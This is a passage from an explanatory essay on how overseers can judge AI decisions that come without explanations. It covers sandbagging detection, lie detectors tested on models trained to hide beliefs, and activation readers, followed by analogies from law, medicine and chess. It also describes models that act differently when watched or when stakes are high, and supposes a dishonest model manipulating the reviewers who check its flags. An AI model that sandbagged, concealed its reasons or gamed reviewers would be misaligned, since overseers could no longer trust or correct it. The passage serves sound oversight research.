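Training on a single correct example from the test did bring every sandbagger back to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on examples from other tests didn't work. If the same is true of reports, a model that learns to explain its harmless decisions may stay silent about the sensitive ones, so the examples should come from the area the overseer is worried about.

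Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on the two sandbaggers. These models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. The adapter never got them to describe exactly what they were doing.

### What another model can say

An overseer can show a second model the same behaviour and ask it for an explanation. If that explanation is clear and correctly predicts new decisions, the behaviour can be explained in words, and a lack of shared concepts can't be why the original model didn't explain it. If the second model also fails, it may just be bad at analysing the behaviour. For example, eye doctors couldn't tell men's retinas from women's until someone else found the differences.

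Comparing how well two models predict the behaviour of one of them can also show that this model has information about itself that the other lacks. In *Looking Inward*, Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did after both had trained on the same facts. A model that does this well clearly has some access to information about itself, so if it then gives no answer on one particular topic, it is more likely to be withholding one.

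In *Strangers to Themselves*, what a model said about AI assistants in general predicted its behaviour better than what it said about itself (0.16 versus 0.04). Both scores are low, but a model with useful knowledge of itself should have done better on the question about itself.

But a model could do worse than an outsider either because it can't see its own reasons or because it is hiding them. An overseer has to repeat the comparison on harmless topics to tell which is true.

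### Putting a model's activity into words

All the tests so far depend on what models write. Researchers can also look for the missing information in a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it works. Ferrara did this with probes, which detected changes that the models couldn't report. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and an overseer may not know what to look for.

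Activation readers try to solve this by describing a model's activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The two are trained together and scored on how closely the reconstruction matches the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions are uninformative at first and become more informative as the reconstruction improves.

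This method is useful because nobody has to know the right descriptions to get them. But the score depends on whether the second copy can use a description, not on whether the description is true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions include false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training doesn't make such claims less common. Anyone can check those claims against the text. An overseer has more reason to worry about claims that nobody can check, such as what the model was planning.

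In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these readers could bring out hidden knowledge, detect when a hint had misled a model, and catch a model that had quietly made something up. Readers improved on all the tests early in training, but longer training made some results worse. The researchers also extended the method to use activations from several layers and several points in the text, and found ways to reduce false claims.

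Another type of reader, called an activation oracle, answers questions about a model's activations. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) asked four oracles to find a secret word that a model had learned but never wrote. The oracles' numerical ratings of their own confidence were useless. Asking for twenty answers and checking how well they agreed was a better guide.

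Tools that read a model's activations may not always be worth the trouble. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a small check in which a model listed 14 details about the film *Her* and got three wrong. The oracle flagged three statements, two of them wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions about its accuracy worked about as well. This was a single example, but it is a good reason to try asking the model first.

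A correct description from a reader shows that the information is in the model and can be put into words. It doesn't show that the model could have described it itself, because the reader was trained specifically for this task and reads directly from a layer that the model may not be able to use when it reports on itself.

### Can a lie detector settle it?

Lie detectors are supposed to give direct evidence that a model believes something other than what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four of them at the UK AI Security Institute.

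- A second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether the model lied.
- A probe reads the model's activity while it writes its answer.
- Another probe asks "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the model's activity as it replies.
- A classifier looks at how the model answers 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie.

The researchers first told models to lie in response to trivia questions that they could answer correctly. Across 31 models, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One treated the user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms, and its chain of thought gave the user's gender as the reason.

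The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. This is partly because the researchers had used the chain of thought to check that the models held their hidden beliefs, and had removed responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of those beliefs. A model that kept its hidden beliefs out of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

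Cooney and colleagues also question whether the models in earlier studies were lying. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. They took the models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to know the user's gender and tested them in new situations where gender mattered. The version that was supposed to think the user was a woman treated the user as a man 23% of the time. What looked like concealment may partly have been the model's failure to consistently believe the user was a woman.

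A model that reflexively denies something can still be withholding it, because a trained habit is enough to stop a model from reporting what it could report. A lie detector might miss this, since the model may not register that it is saying anything false. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model could also have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it, even if the model were honest. A lie detector would not flag that model either. So a negative result rules out neither withholding nor a hidden cause.

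Lie detectors can also miss false answers when a model plays a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested couldn't reliably pick out the false answers. But a model that is fully in character may be representing the claim as true, so it isn't clear that a probe should flag it.

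An overseer can't assume that a detector that works on one model will work on another. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes adding a question about whether the model had answered truthfully, and the reply "Yes", before applying the probe. This improved detection for Llama on some datasets and left it unchanged on others, but made it worse for Qwen.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one tool among several. The detectors are nowhere near good enough to support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has this goal".

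### Combining the evidence

Since each of these tests can mislead, an overseer will usually have to combine several. Bayes' rule shows how. It works with odds, so a 10% chance of withholding becomes odds of 1 to 9. For two independent tests,

odds after = odds before × (a₁ / b₁) × (a₂ / b₂)

where a is how often a result occurs when a model is withholding, and b is how often it occurs when the model can't say, for whatever reason.

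In an example with invented numbers, a model doesn't explain why it rejected a supplier. The overseer lowers the stakes, and the model's report changes. This happens with 60% of models that are withholding a reason and 20% of models that can't give one, so it triples the odds that the model is withholding. The overseer then tries a prefill and gets a reason that correctly predicts the model's other decisions. This happens with 50% of models that are withholding and 5% of the others, so it multiplies the odds by 10. Together, the two results multiply the odds by 30.

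If both tests had found nothing, the factors would have been 0.4 / 0.8 and 0.5 / 0.95, which together multiply the odds by about 0.26.

| Chance of withholding before the tests | After both tests suggest it | After neither test does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 77% | 3% |
| 50% | 97% | 21% |

Given the same two results, one overseer thinks the model probably isn't withholding anything, while another is almost certain that it is. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because models that are withholding something often pass these tests, as Taboo did.

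The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Both use unusual prompts, and some models may change their answers whenever a prompt looks strange. In the extreme case, every model whose report changes in the first test also gives a reason in the second. The second result then adds no evidence, and an overseer who started at 10% should end up at 25%, not 77%. An overseer would do better to combine tests that would fail for different reasons, such as a change in the stakes and a probe of the model's activity.

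Real tests may also be much weaker than these. With the adapter, the sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' contest confessed in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for other models. One confession therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, which would raise a 10% chance to 19%.

An overseer will find it hard to choose a starting probability that a model is withholding its reasons. Psychologists who examine insurance claimants have some figures to use. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* cites a study in which up to 44.6% of the claimants investigated had abnormal scores on tests of whether they were really trying, though an abnormal score doesn't prove faking. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI models, so an overseer should work out the result for several starting probabilities and see whether the decision would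 change.

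## What can an overseer accept in place of an explanation?

Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses couldn't say at first. In later interviews about particular babies, they described a range of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. But before those interviews, a doctor on the ward had to decide whether to treat a baby on a nurse's word alone.

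An overseer is in the same position when a model often seems to be right, can't explain itself, and shows no sign of withholding anything.

### When to trust a hunch

Kahneman and Klein (2009) tell the nurses' story in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Klein had long studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's hunch but settled on the same two conditions.

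- **A regular environment.** There must be cues that reliably go with the outcome, even if nobody can name them. A burning building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs. A share price probably doesn't, because if public information could predict it, the price would already have changed.
- **Practice with prompt, clear feedback.** The expert must have seen enough cases, and found out soon enough what happened, to learn which cues matter.

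An overseer can't accept an expert's confidence in place of an explanation. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, so a few flimsy facts that agree with each other can make someone very sure.

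Both conditions apply to models, though a model can sometimes work in a less regular environment than a person can. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judges with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the people in eight. Formulas can pick up cues too weak for a person to notice, and they use those cues the same way every time. A language model may be less consistent, so an overseer should give it the same case several times and see whether the answer changes.

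The condition about feedback is harder for many models to meet. A network trained on mammograms and the same women's later diagnoses has had excellent feedback. But a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers has mostly had feedback about what people like, so its extensive practice may have taught it to sound right.

Feedback can also mislead the person who checks the record. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, which gave them the disease. A model's predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. If a model predicts that a supplier is about to fail, and all its customers leave because of that prediction, the supplier will probably fail.

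### What a track record leaves out

An overseer who can't examine a model's reasons can still count how often it has been right. For this to work, the overseer has to learn the outcomes, and the model must not have caused them. The overseer also needs outcomes for the cases the model rejected. A bank that refuses everyone its model marks as risky will never find out how many of them would have repaid.

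A good record on one task may be weak evidence of skill at a similar one. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have real skill in some parts of their job and not in others. Auditors may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. Neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends.

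Rare cases are a problem even when the task stays the same. If a model goes wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases will include no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that appears once in 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000. If a model makes no errors in n cases, an overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Three thousand cases without an error therefore support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, and a claim of fewer than one in a million would take about three million.

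This calculation assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. If a model behaves differently when the stakes are high, no number of low-stakes cases will show how it behaves then. The sandbagging models in the last section did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, so testers without it could have worked for years without seeing what the models could do. An employer has the same problem with a bookkeeper who handles small sums honestly for twenty years and then steals a large one.

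An overseer can reduce this risk by hiding tests among real cases, or by collecting the record from cases where the stakes are as high as in the decision at hand. That won't work for decisions that come up only once. It may not work for very capable models either, if they can tell a test from a real case.

Records also go out of date, because developers often replace models and the old version's record doesn't establish that the new one is reliable. Kahneman and Klein accept that an algorithm should sometimes replace human judgment, but only where there are many similar cases, a reliable measure of success and little chance that conditions will change. Someone also has to keep monitoring the algorithm, which is difficult because people pay less attention once it has taken over.

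### Is reliability enough?

Philosophers disagree about whether a good track record can justify relying on a system that nobody understands. Beisbart's (2026) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, starts with a case where it seems to. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction of its predictions have proved very accurate when researchers compared them with data. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing that its next prediction is correct, or at least an excellent approximation.

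*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends a general version of this view called computational reliabilism. It holds that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if they can't see how it produced that output. People rely on their own memories in much the same way. For Durán, evidence of reliability includes the algorithm's past successes, how people designed, coded and maintained it, and how competent those people were.

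Duede (2022) argues that past success alone can't justify relying on a deep learning model, whether that success is the model's own on new data or that of deep learning in science generally. Duede also thinks the usual grounds for trusting instruments and experts don't apply to these models. Someone who trusts a thermometer can appeal to the physics of expanding liquids, and someone who trusts a doctor can ask questions. A neural network comes with no such theory, and it may confabulate answers to questions about itself. Duede asks what could justify relying on these models, and doesn't conclude that nothing could.

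The disagreement is largely about what justifies expecting the next case to go like the earlier ones. For AlphaFold, Duede's standard seems too strict. Scientists can measure some of the structures, the next protein is usually much like others in the record, and the program has no apparent motive to get some proteins wrong deliberately. The objection is much stronger against a general-purpose model that may have goals and can detect who is watching. An overseer needs more than such a model's record to justify expecting it to keep behaving as it has.

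Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that judging reliability requires considering what is at stake and who is involved. A system that is right 95% of the time may be good enough to sort pictures of galaxies but not to refuse people loans. They also argue that anyone who acts on a result needs a justification available to them, and that it isn't enough for the system to happen to be reliable. Few users could test a model themselves, so providing this justification usually takes an institution that divides up the work.

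### Results that anyone can check

Some results need neither a record nor an explanation. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus. Waves may become extremely concentrated for an instant, but according to the conjecture they are far less concentrated at a typical moment. An OpenAI model proved it in every dimension. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October 2026 and a version in Lean the next day.

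Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A proof that passes is valid even if its author was dishonest or found it by luck.

Someone does have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture. Otherwise a model could get credit for proving an easier statement that resembles a famous one. This check is usually far less work than checking the proof, but the computer can't do it. OpenAI also released results on 372 open problems on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. By then there had been three withdrawals and 14 repairs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of that release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some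 of the unformalized results could have issues".

A checked proof also doesn't give anyone the skill used to find it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. The mathematician Terence Tao would judge progress by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*. That is a good test of whether people understand a proof, but an overseer who only has to decide whether the theorem is true doesn't need it.

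Few other decisions allow such a check. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, points out that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, which is unusual among disciplines, and that they can check one without experiments or data from the physical world. Software comes closest, because programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets a formal specification, but the proof covers only what the specification mentions. Scientists can check a predicted protein structure in a laboratory, and doctors can check a diagnosis by waiting, although the wait may harm the patient. If a model recommends one job applicant over another, the employer will never see how the rejected one would have done. No such check exists for a prison sentence, an economic policy or the quality of a short story.

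A partial check is weaker than a proof, though it is tempting to treat the two alike. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, discusses a thought experiment of Tao's in which an AI system designs a cancer treatment. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the system found it. Many patients would gladly take it, but Hullman worries that the system might have got it through the trial by exploiting a weakness in the trial. A proof that passes a sound checker is what the mathematician wanted, whereas passing a trial is only evidence that the treatment will make patients better. This difference matters more the harder a system searches for something that will pass. Hullman adds that when a claim fails and its authors can't explain it, there is nobody to ask what went wrong.

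### Learning from the model's examples

An overseer may also learn what the model knows without being told in words, as novices did when they learned to judge mammograms from feedback. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human.

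The researchers first looked for concepts inside the program. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many lines of play and picks the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues compared its internal activity along the chosen line with its activity along worse ones. For each concept, they looked for a list of numbers, v, that solved this problem:

make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, with v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

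Here zₜ⁺ is the program's activity t moves into the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is its activity at the same point in a worse line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the chosen line as in the worse one at every point. Keeping the total small leaves most of the numbers at zero, so the concept involves only a few parts of the network.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took earlier versions of AlphaZero that rarely chose the later version's moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained them on some of those positions, and tested them on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in grandmasters' games accounted for them at least as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

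Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each.

1. They solved four puzzles for each concept, which gave a starting score.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with the moves AlphaZero would have played.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody told them what the concepts were, or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

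| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

The published table gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but that doesn't fit the 6-point gain printed beside it. A score of 7 out of 16 does, and it also agrees with the 44% in the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues.

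The players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, but the variation between concepts implies at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure luck, but it may have other causes, since there was no comparison group and the new puzzles may have been easier. The researchers also suggest that seeing AlphaZero's moves may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger ones.

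In one puzzle, most players would press an attack on the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies. The grandmasters could often see the point of a particular move after going through it, so they had learned something they could use even though nobody had a good description of it.

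This method appeals to an overseer because a person ends up with the judgment. People can question that person, hold them responsible and ask them to apply what they learned to a case the model has never seen. But the learner probably has to be nearly good enough already, and even world champions still missed AlphaZero's move in more than half of the final puzzles.

The method also passes on the model's flaws. Matching AlphaZero is a sensible goal because its results show that it plays better than people. But if loan officers learned from a biased model's decisions, they would learn the bias and might defend it as professional intuition. A model that chose its own teaching examples could leave out those that reveal its flaws. It is safer to teach from cases where the right answer is known independently of the model.

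### A second look

Even when none of these substitutes justifies accepting a judgment, the judgment may still be worth investigating. Suppose a model flags 50 women whose mammograms look normal to radiologists, and five of them have cancer (the numbers are invented). Treating all 50 for cancer would be indefensible, but many hospitals might consider it worthwhile to give them all an MRI scan, which would mean nine unnecessary scans for each cancer found.

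The second look has to be able to find what the model detected. Re-examining the same X-ray may not be enough, so the hospital needs a different kind of test or an earlier follow-up appointment. Radiologists should also record an opinion before seeing the flag, because people who know an algorithm's result may go along with it.

This arrangement works best when the extra check takes few resources and the overseer can undo its effects. For example, an overseer may have good reason to hold a shipment for a day when a model objects without explanation, but has little reason to release a shipment that someone else has stopped just because the model approves it without explanation.

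A dishonest model can still do harm even when reviewers take a second look at the cases it flags. A model that favours one supplier could keep flagging the others until the delays ruined them. It could also flag so many cases that the reviewers stopped reading carefully, or fail to flag the one that mattered. An overseer should therefore check a random sample of unflagged cases too. These checks also fill the gap left in the model's track record when nobody finds out what happened to the cases it passed over.

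### What the police have to say

American law treats police officers' hunches in much this way. In 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective who had been a policeman for 39 years, noticed two men on a street corner. He couldn't say precisely why they caught his attention, only that they "didn't look right". He watched them take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, stopped them and found that two of the group were carrying guns.

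In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the search. It held that an officer who stops someone must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", and that a "hunch" is not enough. McFadden could keep watching on a hunch because watching needs no legal justification. What he then saw justified the stop.

Under the rule, the officer must give evidence that a judge can assess, but doesn't have to reveal what caused the suspicion. The Court made this clearer in *Whren v. United States* (1996), which held that a traffic stop with a proper legal basis is constitutionally reasonable whatever the officer's real motive. That standard would not satisfy an overseer who suspects a hidden purpose.

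A duty to give reasons can also produce stock reasons. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that New York's police had been stopping people unconstitutionally, and criticised the form that let officers justify a stop by ticking a box for "furtive movements". Officers can meet a demand for reasons with a phrase like that without saying much about what they saw.

### Medicines that nobody understands

Doctors and drug regulators are much more willing to do without explanations. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works, but they want good evidence that it is safe and effective.

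In a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex John London used such examples to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, London argued, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible account of why something should work. For example, doctors used to give some heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that irregular beats can lead to sudden death. A large trial in the late 1980s found that patients who took either of two such drugs were more likely to die than those who took a placebo.

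This is a strong argument for testing a diagnostic model on real patients and judging it by the results, but it is weaker for models that do many different things. Every tablet in a batch is meant to be the same, and a tablet can't behave better because it is in a trial. Researchers can also decide at random who takes it. Patients can refuse it, while someone whose loan application a model rejected had no such choice.

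### What Europeans can demand

European law is mainly concerned with people in that last position. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had given them a poor credit rating.

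The Court ruled that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, since few people could understand it. Telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

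This standard is stricter than the one in *Terry*. The explanation must faithfully describe what was done with the data, and the person must be able to understand it. A reasonable argument that the applicant was a bad risk would not be enough if the system had not used it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers some decisions people make with the help of AI. It applies to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, where the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An employer might be able to comply by saying that the model ranked the applicants and a manager interviewed the top ten, without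 saying why the model ranked anyone as it did.

Under the Act's original timetable, this right would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal doesn't change Article 86, but it delays the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so under that timetable a company could argue that the right doesn't cover any systems yet. The right in the data protection regulation doesn't depend on those dates.

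Neither law requires the explanation to come from the model. A lender can change an applicant's income or address, run the model again and report whether the result changes, even if the model's own account of its decision would be a confabulation. This works well when one or two facts determined the result. When the model has added up hundreds of weak cues, the truthful answer may be that no single change would have altered the result. The 2025 ruling doesn't settle whether an applicant must accept that answer.
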